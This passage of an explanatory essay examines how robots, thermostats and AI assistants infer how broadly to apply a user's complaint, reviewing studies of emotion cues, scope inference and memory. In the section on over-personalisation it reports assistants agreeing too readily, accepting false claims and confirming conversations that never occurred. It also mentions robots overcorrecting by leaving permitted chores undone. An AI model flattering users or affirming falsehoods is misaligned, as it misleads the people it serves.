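If the parent sounds angry, the robot should probably ask before it moves anything else. If the parent sounds disappointed, it should look for a better place for the jars. A robot that used emotion as a reward would learn in both cases that putting jars in that cupboard is bad.

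But the evidence approach needs a robot that can tell anger from disappointment, and the drone's software had trouble even telling positive from negative. Suppose the robot mistakes each emotion for the other 30% of the time. When it detects anger, the probability that the parent minded not being asked is then only 38%, and the bad cupboard is the leading explanation at 42%. Detecting anger is no longer reliable enough to change which explanation the robot favors.

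The error rate will also vary between households. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that an expression's meaning may depend on the person and the context. They warn that a system like theirs may work worse for groups underrepresented in its training data. Their own data came from 17 people, and the drone's teachers all had an academic background. Li and colleagues, whose museum visitors came from more than 27 countries, say that cultural differences, among other things, may have affected their results. A robot that has learned what annoyance looks like in one country could easily misjudge a family from another.

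Even a robot that recognised every emotion correctly would need to know what usually causes each one. Broekens says that appraisal theories are too vague to program directly, so designers have to fill the gaps with their own assumptions. The Bayesian models are precise, but researchers have tested them on gambling and game shows, where everyone knows the rules and the stakes. They also capture what observers think a player feels, which may differ from what the player feels.

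An emotion can also have a cause that isn't obvious from the situation. Broekens imagines a robot that shows fear when someone suggests a trip to a rollercoaster park. The robot is worried that the rain will make it rust, but it looks as if it's afraid of rollercoasters. The parent's anger about the kitchen could likewise have a cause that the household robot hasn't considered.

### What a raised voice can show

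A robot might also use the strength of an emotion, assuming that people get more upset about things that matter more to them. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*. They asked 14 people to guide an agent that had to carry a nut to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The participants could say only "yes" and "no", and the researchers told them to speak as they would to a two-year-old. The agent was secretly another person, who could hear the participant but couldn't see the nut, the squirrel or the bombs.

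A raised voice was a good sign that a teacher disapproved, but a poor guide to how bad the agent's move had been. Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly louder than "yes". But loudness was significantly related to how good or bad the move was for only three teachers, in the wrong direction for one of them, and there was no relationship across the whole group. This is a weak result, especially since the measure used the words as well as the volume, counting a loud "yes" as positive and a loud "no" as negative.

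Tone may become more useful once an agent knows the speaker. In a second study, one person played three Atari games while saying "yes" and "no", and the pitch of their "no" tended to be higher when the game was going worse. The correlation was strong in one game (−0.77) but weak in another (−0.12). Knierim and colleagues also retrained a TAMER agent on recordings of four teachers from the squirrel game, adjusting for how each of them normally spoke. Using tone as well as words improved what the agent learned from three of the four.

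The strength of the emotion in a complaint is hard to interpret, partly because irritation builds up. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues listened to people talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose which toy buildings to knock down. People's vocal feedback was often intensely emotional. It started before the dinosaur had finished acting, and it depended on how well the dinosaur had done earlier. A sharp remark about the jars may similarly be a response to a month of small annoyances.

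Mood adds to this. A simple model treats the strength of a complaint as a sum:

$$\text{strength} = \text{usual level} + \text{importance} + \text{build-up} + \text{mood}$$

Suppose the parent sounds 3 points more upset than usual on a ten-point scale. If importance, build-up and mood are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the best estimate is that each contributed 1 point. If the robot has logged no recent problems, it can rule out build-up and assign 1.5 points each to importance and mood. But if mood also has twice the standard deviation of importance, importance accounts for only 0.6 of the 3 points. In that case, a robot that attributed all 3 points to the importance of the jars would overestimate it by a factor of five.

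A bad mood can change what people think as well as how they sound. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported being less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people use their mood as information about whatever they are judging, and stop when they notice its real cause. Much larger studies have since found little or no effect of weather on life satisfaction, so the size of the original effect is doubtful. But if the explanation is even partly right, a parent who has had a terrible day at work may sincerely believe that the kitchen is worse than it is.

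The robot could check whether the parent uses the same tone with everyone. If they snapped at the teenager and the cat before they opened the spice cupboard, mood probably explains much of their tone. The robot could also mention the bad day, as the interviewer did, though few people would welcome that from the robot they are complaining about.

### Why strength says little about scope

If a complaint is strong because the matter is important, it makes sense for the robot to put the jars back at once instead of the next morning, and perhaps to give more weight to keeping them in sight. But the strength of the complaint is not a reason to apply the lesson to the flour, the scissors and the towels.

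A loud complaint is evidence that someone wants a broad change only if people are more likely to be loud when they want a broad change than when they want a narrow one. There's no obvious reason why they would be. Someone may shout about one chipped mug that belonged to their grandmother, and mildly mention that they'd like the labels to face forwards in every cupboard. If loudness is equally likely either way, it shouldn't change the agent's estimate of how broad a change the person wants, even if they also say "always", which people rarely mean literally.

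Anger that has built up over several incidents is a partial exception. If the parent is furious because the robot has already hidden the scissors, the charger and the school forms, the lesson probably should extend beyond spices. But the evidence for that is the list of hidden objects, which the robot can look up in its log. If the log lists only the spice jars, the robot should hesitate to infer a wider problem from the parent's tone.

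A designer could test whether a software assistant mistakes anger for a sign that a complaint applies more broadly. The test would send the assistant the same complaint about a misfiled receipt twice, once worded calmly and once angrily. The assistant might reasonably respond faster to the angry version, but if the anger also leads it to refile invoices and contracts that nobody mentioned, it has made this mistake.

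Robots that rely on how strongly people complain can also change too little. For most of the teachers in the squirrel game, a worse move didn't reliably produce a louder "no". A robot that saved its biggest changes for the loudest complaints would neglect people who don't get louder when the problem is more serious, and in a family it would mostly serve whoever shouts. Adjusting for each person's normal volume, as Knierim and colleagues did, helps with people who are always loud or always quiet, but not with a parent who uses the same even tone to report crumbs on the counter and a pan handle within the baby's reach. The robot has to recognise from the words alone that the pan is more urgent.

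## How far should one complaint reach?

Suppose the robot has correctly worked out that the parent was complaining about the spice jars and wants them in sight. It puts them back on the counter, but it still has to decide what else the complaint applies to. The parent may want only the jars in sight, or every kitchen item they use daily (such as the coffee tin), or everything in the kitchen (including the fish kettle that comes out at Christmas), or everything in the house.

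If the robot chooses too narrow a scope, it will hide the coffee tin next week and hear the same complaint again. If it chooses too wide a scope, it will stop tidying. The complaint fits all four scopes equally well, because each one includes the jars.

### Averaging over the possible scopes

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people and animals. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2002), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, imagine a doctor who knows that one healthy patient has a hormone level of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that both too much and too little of the hormone are harmful. The doctor wants to know which other levels are healthy. Many ranges contain 60, and the doctor can give each of them a probability. The probability that some other level $y$ is healthy is then the total probability of the ranges that contain it:

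$$P(y \text{ is in scope} \mid x) = \sum_{h \,\ni\, y} P(h \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the example and each $h$ is a possible scope. A level of 65 lies in more of the candidate ranges than a level of 90, so it is more likely to fall within the correct one.

A complaint's scope can be a set of things that share a property, not just a range. If 60 is an example of some mathematical concept, 50 is more likely than 51 to be another example, although 51 is closer, because 50 shares more mathematical properties with 60. In the kitchen, a jam jar looks more like a spice jar than the coffee tin does, but to the parent, the coffee tin may have more in common with the spice jar.

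Suppose that after the complaint the robot gives the four scopes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from narrowest to widest. The coffee tin belongs to every scope except the narrowest, so the probability that the lesson covers it is 60%. For the fish kettle it is 30%, and for the bath towels 10%. The robot can therefore leave the coffee tin where it is and keep putting the towels away, without committing to one scope.

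Further complaints could narrow the scope if they are a random sample of the things the parent minds about. Suppose the parent complains about the cumin, then the paprika, then the cloves, and that 12 of the 200 things in the kitchen are spice jars. If the parent minded about all 200, the chance of getting a spice every time would be $(12/200)^3$, or about 1 in 4,600, whereas it would be certain if the parent minded only about the spices. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call the resulting preference for smaller sets the size principle. It explains why several similar examples should make a learner generalise less than one example does.

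But the parent can complain only about things the robot has moved. If it has moved only spices, all three complaints will be about spices however broad the parent's objection is, so they can't help the robot choose a scope. Tenenbaum and Griffiths give equal credit to every scope that fits the examples when a learner finds them by trial and error. To choose between scopes, the robot needs to know whether the parent complained when it moved other things.

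### What six quiet moves are worth

Over the next two weeks, the robot puts six rarely used kitchen items into cupboards, and nobody complains. If the parent cares only about the jars or about things they use daily, all six moves were fine and the silence is expected. If the parent cares about everything in the kitchen or the house, all six moves were unwelcome, but the parent said nothing each time.

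How surprising that would be depends on the parent. If an unwelcome move draws a complaint 30% of the time, the chance of six silences in a row is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. If it draws one only 5% of the time, the chance is $0.95^6$, or about 74%. Multiplying the two wider scopes by this figure and rescaling all four so that they add up to 1 gives:

| | After the complaint | After six quiet moves, if the parent complains 30% of the time | After six quiet moves, if the parent complains 5% of the time |
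|---|---|---|---|
| Jars only | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Kitchen things used daily | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Everything in the kitchen | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Everything in the house | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Chance that the lesson covers the fish kettle | 30% | 5% | 24% |

The robot can be fairly confident about putting the fish kettle away with the more vocal parent, but it has learned very little from the same six moves with the quieter one. The scope a robot should infer therefore depends on how readily the person complains, and a robot with one setting for every household will get some of them wrong.

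The lower figure is probably more realistic here, even for a parent who complains a lot, because they are unlikely to look for a fish kettle in March and so wouldn't notice that it had moved. The robot would do better to count only the moves the parent has had a chance to notice, for example by fetching the item from its new place.

If the robot thinks 30% and 5% are equally likely to be the right figure, the two wider scopes should have a combined probability of about 15%. The robot shouldn't treat the six silences as six separate pieces of evidence about the kitchen, because a parent who rarely complains would stay silent all six times.

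The robot can't learn from this kind of silence, however long it lasts, whether the parent cares about the jars alone or about everything they use daily. In either case nobody would mind about the fish kettle, so the odds stay at 4 to 3. The robot would learn more from moving something the parent uses every day. Suppose it puts the coffee tin away, and the parent is the more vocal one. Silence would raise the probability of "jars only" from 54% to 63%. A complaint would eliminate "jars only" and raise "kitchen things used daily" from 41% to 89%. That's a much bigger change than six silences produced, but learning more is a poor reason to put away something the parent uses every day.

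All of this assumes the robot already has the four scopes to choose from. In practice it has to generate them, and most recent systems use a language model to do this.

### Rules from examples and corrections

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a few examples of where a person keeps things, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarised these as the rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, then used it to place things that weren't among the examples.

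Across 96 written scenarios, the model chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects when it first summarized the examples, compared with 78.5% without a summary. With summaries written by people, it reached 97.5%. In physical tests, a robot that used the method put away 85.0% of the objects.

The choice of language model also affected how widely the lessons applied. An older model often just listed the example objects instead of finding what they had in common. It placed 84.1% of the examples correctly but only 75.7% of the new objects. This is the opposite of overcorrection, and at home the parent would have to complain about every object separately.

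TidyBot has an easier job than the kitchen robot because its examples include contrasts. The dark shirts in the closet show that the drawer rule doesn't cover every shirt. The parent's complaint identifies only one wrong place for one set of objects. The six moves that drew no complaint could supply the missing contrast. Given that the spice jars don't belong in the cupboard but the fish kettle does, a language model might infer that the parent wants everyday things within reach. But it would be treating silence as approval, which carries the risks just described.

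*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that learns from spoken corrections. A person interrupts a robot arm with remarks such as "You should open the drawer first." A language model classifies the remark as being about the plan or about a detail of the movement, and the robot tries again. Once the task is done, the model records what might be useful later, such as the fact that the robot can hold only one thing at a time.

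DROC retrieves a saved lesson about how to grip something only if the new task is similar in meaning to the earlier one and the objects look alike, so the arm doesn't grasp a knob as if it were a bar-shaped handle. But it can use the user's preferences in any later task.

This helped in the tests. For example, the robot learned while putting scissors away that the user wanted stationery in the white drawer, and could then use that preference when it cleaned a table. On new tasks that depended on a user's preferences, the robot needed an average of 0.5 corrections, compared with 1 for a version that only reused old plans. Zha and colleagues ran three trials of each scenario, so these figures are rough.

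In a system like this, the wording of the note largely determines how broadly the robot applies a complaint. "The user wants the spice jars in sight" is harmless in any room, but "The user dislikes having things in cupboards" would also affect where the robot puts the towels, toys and winter coats. Both notes are reasonable summaries of the same complaint.

A robot can also store a correction as a relation between objects. In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), 12 people corrected where a robot arm packed things. Some corrections went through a remote human operator and others through a voice system that accepted a fixed set of commands, such as "5 cm to the right of Object 2". The robot kept the relation and applied it again after the researchers rearranged the other objects. The voice system did about as well as the operator on two of the three kinds of packing task.

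If the kitchen robot recorded the preferred location as "beside the hob", the preference would still apply in a new kitchen layout, while "on the left-hand counter" might not. But someone has to say which relation matters, and a user who complains "I can't find anything" hasn't specified one.

### Showing a model where the feedback stops

*RLVF* introduces C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), a method that turns one sentence of feedback into training data for a language model. The data includes examples of where the lesson doesn't apply, while the systems described so far concentrate on where it does.

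Suppose the user wants only code, with no explanation, in answer to specific questions about programming in Python. GPT-4 first lists kinds of request that the feedback might affect. It then writes requests on both sides of the line, and a general collection of prompts supplies a third set:

| Set | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a simple queue in Python | Give only the code |
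| Near scope | Say whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing | Answer as before |
| Out of scope | Say when the Haitian revolution began | Answer as before |

The near-scope requests are meant to mislead the model by sharing words or subject matter with the feedback. A model that had learned "be brief whenever Python comes up" would get them wrong.

The model that is to learn from the feedback answers every request in its usual way. It then rewrites its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises a combined loss, a measure of how far the model still is from the desired behaviour:

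$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

The first term comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO) and shrinks as the rewritten answers become more probable relative to the originals. The other two use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and shrink as the model becomes more likely to repeat its old answers. The two $\lambda$s set the weight on preserving other behaviour.

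The researchers tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which GPT-4 wrote. For each one, they gathered 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope requests, and kept some for testing. They separately measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied and how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same.

| Method | Improvement in scope (higher is better) | Change elsewhere (lower is better) |
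|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Train with DPO on in-scope answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt caused a lot of overcorrection, even with an instruction to use it only where relevant. Asking the model to consider relevance before answering halved the overcorrection, but the model then failed to apply much of the feedback that was relevant. Training only on answers where the feedback applied spread the change just as widely, so the examples of where to stop did much to limit its spread.

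According to the paper's summary, C3PO reduced overgeneralisation by 30% compared with putting feedback in the prompt. The fall in the table's averages is larger, from 0.50 to 0.15. Where the feedback did apply, C3PO performed moderately worse, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.68.

These tests used Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards, and today's assistants may keep to a stated scope better. GPT-4 classified requests as in scope or only near it, and it also graded the answers for most of the feedback. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with GPT-4's classification of where the feedback applies, which may differ from the user's.

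That would be a bigger problem for complaints. The researchers chose feedback that clearly applied in some situations and not in others. "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" specifies which messages it covers. "I can't find anything" has no stated boundary, so GPT-4 would have to invent one, and training would then make the robot follow it precisely, even if it was wrong.

A household robot could still use the near-scope test without retraining. Before adopting the rule "keep jars in sight", it could list things that resemble spice jars, such as jam jars, vitamin bottles and the jar of spare buttons, and check whether the rule would change how it handles them. If so, the rule probably needs narrower wording.

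### Ideas that connect different chores

A complaint about one object should sometimes change how a robot treats many others. A person who doesn't want a robot to handle a porcelain vase probably doesn't want it to handle the wine glasses either, because both are fragile. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) describes a system called TAACo (Task Adaptation using Abstract Concepts) that uses such connections to decide, for each chore, whether the robot should act now, act later, remind the person or do nothing.

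In TAACo, GPT-4 first rates how well each part of a chore fits a list of concepts, such as whether an object is fragile or an activity is mundane. A small neural network then learns from one person's feedback which concepts matter to them. When people explain their preferences, TAACo can add new concepts to the list, and training pushes the network to rely on the reasons they gave.

Patel and Chernova interviewed five older adults about 74 to 85 chores each. Agreement between them was low, averaging 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A robot that bases its first guess about scope on other families could therefore be very wrong. Writing the participants' preferences as explicit rules would have taken 76.5 rules for every 100 scenarios, which would have saved them little effort over answering case by case.

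With 40 pieces of feedback from a person, TAACo predicted what that person wanted in 71% of new cases. This was 16% better than GPT-4 with the same feedback in its prompt and 54% better than a system of explicit rules. With ten pieces, TAACo did about as well as GPT-4. A household robot that receives one complaint a week would take about nine months to collect 40.

The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. Most of GPT-4's errors involved doing something the person didn't want the robot to do. TAACo did this in only 9% of cases and more often left a chore undone. Leaving a chore undone is safer when it involves a drill or a hot stove, but a robot that overcorrects would make the same mistake. After one complaint in the kitchen, for example, it might stop putting things away.

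Many of the remaining errors came from the concepts themselves. When Patel and Chernova replaced GPT-4's ratings with the participants' own judgements where available, accuracy rose from 71% to 89%. GPT-4 had, for example, rated a pot as involving an open flame. People also differ in how far they apply the same concept. One participant was too particular about cooking to let the robot mix cake batter, while another was happy to trust it with a recipe.

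### Checking a new rule against the past

A robot with a record of earlier decisions can test a proposed lesson against them before adopting it. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) built such a test into CLIPR, the system they present in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*. CLIPR uses a language model to ask the user a few questions and write the answers up as rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." If the agent's accuracy later drops unexpectedly, CLIPR may ask another question and draft a revision. It adopts the revision only if the new rules would have done at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the user has already judged.

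CLIPR chose the preferred action in 83% of cases on a set of ambiguous kitchen requests, compared with 75% for TidyBot's method. On a tidying task with many more objects and places, it scored only 48%, still better than the alternatives. Both tests used invented preferences and a language model as the user. In a study with 30 people who each answered up to five questions at the start, CLIPR was right 84% of the time on familiar kinds of request and 87% on unfamiliar ones. GATE, which also asks questions but doesn't turn the answers into rules, scored 70% and 85%.

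The check on revisions can guard against overcorrection. Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers, and CLIPR accepted only eight of the 33 resulting revisions. Similarly, suppose the kitchen robot responds to the complaint by drafting the rule "Never put kitchen things in cupboards." All six of the moves that drew no complaint would have broken that rule, so the robot will reject it if it counts those moves as successes.

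It is unclear whether the robot should count the six moves as successes. If this parent objects to only 5% of unwelcome moves, the rule may be right and all six may have been unwelcome. CLIPR avoids this problem by assuming that the user accepts or rejects every decision and names the better option after each rejection. It also assumes that preferences stay the same. A robot that favors rules that fit its past successes could be slow to learn that the family has bought a spice rack and now wants the counter clear.

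*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs less from the user. In its example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the user says, "Not there." The user may be worried about the laptop or the edge. The next time, the laptop is in the middle of the table, so the old spot is fine if the laptop was the problem, but still bad if it was the edge.

Their method, which they call a scope ladder, starts with memory. If the robot has already had a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical situation, it follows that verdict. Otherwise it combines three predictions, one from memories of similar situations, one from a list of about 1,800 possible rules, and one from a learner that can pick up patterns the rules don't cover. Each predictor's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probabilities it gave to the verdicts that actually followed:

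$$\omega_c \propto \pi_c \prod_i p_c(y_i)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the starting weight of predictor $c$, and $p_c(y_i)$ is the probability the predictor assigned to verdict $y_i$ before being updated on that verdict. FLEX, the system described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses a language model to judge how far a correction reaches. In the scope ladder, broad rules gain influence only if they have predicted this person's verdicts well.

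Zhang and colleagues tested the ladder on 150 simulated tabletops. In new situations, a robot using the ladder took 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs, compared with 15.1 for a robot that relied on memory alone. When situations often repeated, the figures were 6.9 and 9.4. In a separate experiment, the rule-based predictors did better than memory in new situations but worse in familiar ones. The full ladder, which uses both, did better than either in both kinds of situation.

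The ladder's weak point is that it follows outdated memories when the hidden requirement changes without warning and old situations come back. In those cases, it did slightly worse than memory alone. In a separate simulation with 120 jobs for each method, the ladder completed 96 jobs acceptably, compared with 94 for an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol that could store examples and edit its own rules. The ladder asked fewer optional questions (6 against 11) but attempted more wrong actions (13 against 9). The GPT-6.1 Sol agent also ran out of time on seven decisions, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

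### What a missing reason costs

All these systems receive clearer feedback than the parent gave:

| System | What the person provides | What sets the scope |
|---|---|---|
| TidyBot | Several correct placements, in advance | A language model's summary |
| DROC | Explicit corrections while the robot works | The wording of a note, and similarity for lessons about movement |
| C3PO | A sentence that describes the desired behaviour | GPT-4's examples of where it does and doesn't apply |
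| TAACo | The preferred response to each chore, often with a reason | Concepts that the chores share |
| CLIPR | Answers to questions, then a verdict on every decision | Written rules, checked against past decisions |
| Scope ladder | A yes or no after every completed action, and a few full sets of answers at the start | Whichever predictor has the best record |

The scope ladder comes closest to the conditions a kitchen robot would face, since it can learn from a bare "Not there." But it also receives a "yes" when it gets something right, so it never has to interpret silence.

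TAACo gives the best indication of how much reasons help. When Patel and Chernova stopped training it on people's explanations, its accuracy on new chores fell from 71% to 64%. When it was right about a chore, it also identified the person's reason 26% of the time, down from 74%. The full effect of having no reasons may be larger, because this version apparently kept the concepts that people's explanations had added to its list.

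As with the jars and the oil bottles, the reason for a complaint determines what the robot should do elsewhere. Someone who won't let a robot turn on the stove because of the fire risk probably doesn't want it to light candles either, but may be happy for it to chop onions. Someone who refuses because they love cooking may not mind the robot lighting candles but want to chop the onions themselves.

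In the kitchen, a few extra words would help, such as "I use those every day." If people say this 60% of the time when they care about everything they use daily, and 10% of the time under each of the other scopes, hearing it would raise the probability of "kitchen things used daily" from 30% to 72%. If the robot instead put away fish kettles and cake tins and the parent said nothing, the probability could never rise above 43%, however many the robot put away.

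## How do home devices and assistants overcorrect?

A robot that has understood a complaint can still apply the lesson too widely, too strongly or for too long. Household robots are too new to have much of a record of this, so the best evidence from real homes comes from a thermostat that learned from its owners.

### What the Nest learned from a visit

The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in October 2011. It took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from people's temperature adjustments, and it kept revising it as they made more. Its makers didn't publish the algorithm. Yang and Newman, in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought one. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks.

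One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, so the family turned the temperature down, and the thermostat treated this as a daily preference. He said he couldn't "train it to make different assumptions". The cooler setting was right during her visit, but the thermostat couldn't detect that it should end when she left.

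A device can also generalise too widely from one adjustment. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) quotes an owner who set his thermostat to 75°F at 4:30 on a Wednesday and then found the same setting on the other four weekdays. That would suit someone who keeps the same hours all week, but as far as he could tell, the thermostat had generalised from one day.

Several owners complained of something closer to excessive strength. They had expected the thermostat to work out a sensible average, but it seemed to copy each adjustment in full. The difference comes down to the size of the step in a simple update rule:

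$$\text{new setting} = \text{old setting} + \alpha\,(\text{chosen temperature} - \text{old setting})$$

Suppose the evening setting is 74°F and someone turns it down to 70°F once. If $\alpha$ is 1, the thermostat copies the change and the new setting is 70°F. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new setting is 73.6°F, so one unusual evening has little effect. But if a guest stays for two weeks and the family chooses 70°F every evening, the setting falls to about 70.9°F even with $\alpha$ at 0.1. A small $\alpha$ limits the effect of a single change, but it doesn't prevent the setting from staying too low after the guest leaves.

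Nine participants said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said it didn't learn well. One of the eight called it "arrogant" for undercorrecting, because it changed the temperature back after someone had chosen 75°F for the evening.

Owners worked around the problem. One man adjusted his new thermostat constantly in the first week because it was fun, and it learned a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased everything and limited himself to three adjustments a day. Later he deleted some temporary changes it had stored, after which it seemed to stop learning, and he assumed this was his fault. Another man entered his schedule by hand because he didn't want the thermostat to learn from his family. Others regularly checked the schedule for strange entries. All this took work the thermostat was supposed to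 save, and an owner who makes fewer adjustments also gives it less to learn from.

People can overcorrect too. One diarist was working at home when the thermostat registered the house as empty and let it warm to about 80°F. He switched off absence detection. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted his decision, but left the feature off because he expected it to fail again.

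Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging" as a remedy, though they did not test it. The thermostat would learn from adjustments by default, and people would mark the few it should ignore. This would have helped the man with the visiting daughter if he had thought to mark the change. Yang and Newman expect that people won't always know at the time that an adjustment is an exception. People may find it easier to say so afterwards, but it isn't clear when a machine should ask.

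The study has limits. Eighteen of the 19 main users were men, and most participants were affluent and comfortable with technology. The thermostat was an early version that learned its schedule only from temperature changes. Turning a dial also differs from complaining because it gives an exact temperature and time but no reason. Someone who says "It's freezing in here" doesn't specify a temperature, but may add "now that Anna's gone home", which is the kind of information the Nest lacked. An assistant built on a language model can at least store that remark.

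### Preferences in the wrong context

Storing the remark is not enough. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li and colleagues) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether assistants learn how people want to be helped. It has four simulated users, whose preferences come largely from transcripts of characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed so that a language model can't recognise them. Each user has 14 kinds of preference, such as how much explanation they want and whether the assistant may act without approval, with separate settings for work and personal life.

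Each assistant has 99 sessions with each user over four simulated months. Users reveal their settings only through their reactions to what the assistant does, and automatic checks block any message that reveals a setting directly. In five of the sessions, something the assistant did turns out badly, and the user changes one preference.

Li and colleagues tested four memory systems with four language models. In the "file" system, a language model condenses older conversations into a file of notes, and the assistant reads the whole file every time. The other three store messages or extracted facts and search for those most similar to the user's latest message.

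| Memory | Correct choices | Correct in both contexts, where they differ | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| File | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 (search) | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS (search) | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |

Random choices would have been correct 45.2% of the time, so most of these assistants learned almost nothing from four months of reactions. The file improved their choices and helped them keep up with changes, but it made them slightly worse at telling work from personal life. In 26.9% of the pairs where the work and personal settings differed, the assistant used one context's setting for both.

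For example, one user asked the assistant during a personal session to deal with one task at a time, and the file listed this under a general heading. The user later objected at work, where they wanted related matters organised together, but the file listed the objection only as a narrow exception. Three of the four language models still handled one task at a time at work in every repeat of the test. A kitchen robot would make the same mistake if it recorded "the parent wants things left out" without adding "in the kitchen".

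The example is more convincing than the percentages. The 26.9% corresponds to 58 of 216 trials, but those trials repeat only 18 pairs of preferences from four invented people. The fall from 21.8% to 14.4% is a difference of 16 trials. Memory also may not have caused all of the carry-over, since most wrong choices matched what the same model chose without memory.

The search systems failed for a different reason. In a sample of test decisions, they gave the assistant a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. Yet in the two decisions that Li and colleagues examined closely, all the systems had stored the preference. In one, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. When the assistant later had to decide how readily to contact this user, one search system found the reminder but not the objection. The other two found only records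 of events. All three assistants chose to make contact often, which was the opposite of what the user wanted.

This happens because a search for similar text finds records on the same subject. A request about Friday's meeting resembles other messages about meetings, but "Don't remind me unless I ask" doesn't mention meetings. If the parent says "Put the shopping away", a search would probably find old notes about shopping and miss "Ask before you move my things". *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes the same weakness in the case of one simulated user whose tastes in food changed. The search system could not rank outdated records lower or find lasting preferences outside the immediate topic, and a summary written by a language model did better.

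### Memory in every answer

An assistant that always has its notes in view may use them when nobody wants it to. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalisation and divides it into three kinds. The assistant can bring up the user's history where it is irrelevant. It can agree too readily, for instance by accepting a false claim or confirming a conversation that never took place. Or it can give nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps drawing on the same memory.

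The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users. In one, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages, and the answer should not mention kitchen tools. On questions this unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple search over past conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that builds a profile of the user.

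Adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1% across all the models and memory systems. Hu and colleagues found that the systems returned memories even when none were relevant. The models then gave these memories more than twice as much attention per word as the question itself (attention is the weight a language model puts on each part of its input). A household robot with the same tendency might read "keep the jars in sight" while clearing the counter for a party, and leave the jars among the glasses. The lesson would then be too strong, because it would override the more important request to clear the counter.

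These figures probably overstate the problem for current assistants. The models are old, and language models wrote the questions. A model without memory has little opportunity to misuse it, so using one as the baseline makes models with memory look worse. More than half of the questions test repetition, which the benchmark measures by how similar the answers are, but some repetition is desirable. For example, every recipe for someone with a nut allergy should take the allergy into account. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that memory could increase or reduce over-personalisation, depending on the model.

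Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model used them. The most effective ones raised benchmark scores by up to 20.0%, but some of them lowered scores on a separate recall test by up to 8.5%. The methods that left recall intact raised benchmark scores by at most 6.7%. C3PO, which trains a model on examples of where feedback stops applying, had a milder version of this trade-off.

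### Preferences that the assistant ignores

Assistants can avoid these problems by using memory less, but people then need more turns to finish their tasks. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), by their third session, people needed 6 turns to finish a coding session with an assistant that remembered their preferences, compared with 10 with an assistant without memory. On a mixture of tasks, they needed 4 turns instead of 8.

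Assistants also ignore preferences stated earlier in the same conversation. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) used a test in which the user states a preference, talks about other things for ten turns and then asks for something the preference affects. An assistant built on GPT-4o-mini followed the preference in only 3.3% of cases when it had the whole conversation available, compared with 1.4% when it had no memory of the preference.

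Leto, their own memory system, raised it to 60.5%, while the next best system reached 44.2%. Between conversations, Leto writes a short profile of what the user always wants, then gives it to the assistant with every request. This avoids the problem with searching for similar text. In the test, the preference reached the assistant 84% of the time, and the assistant then followed it in 64% of cases.

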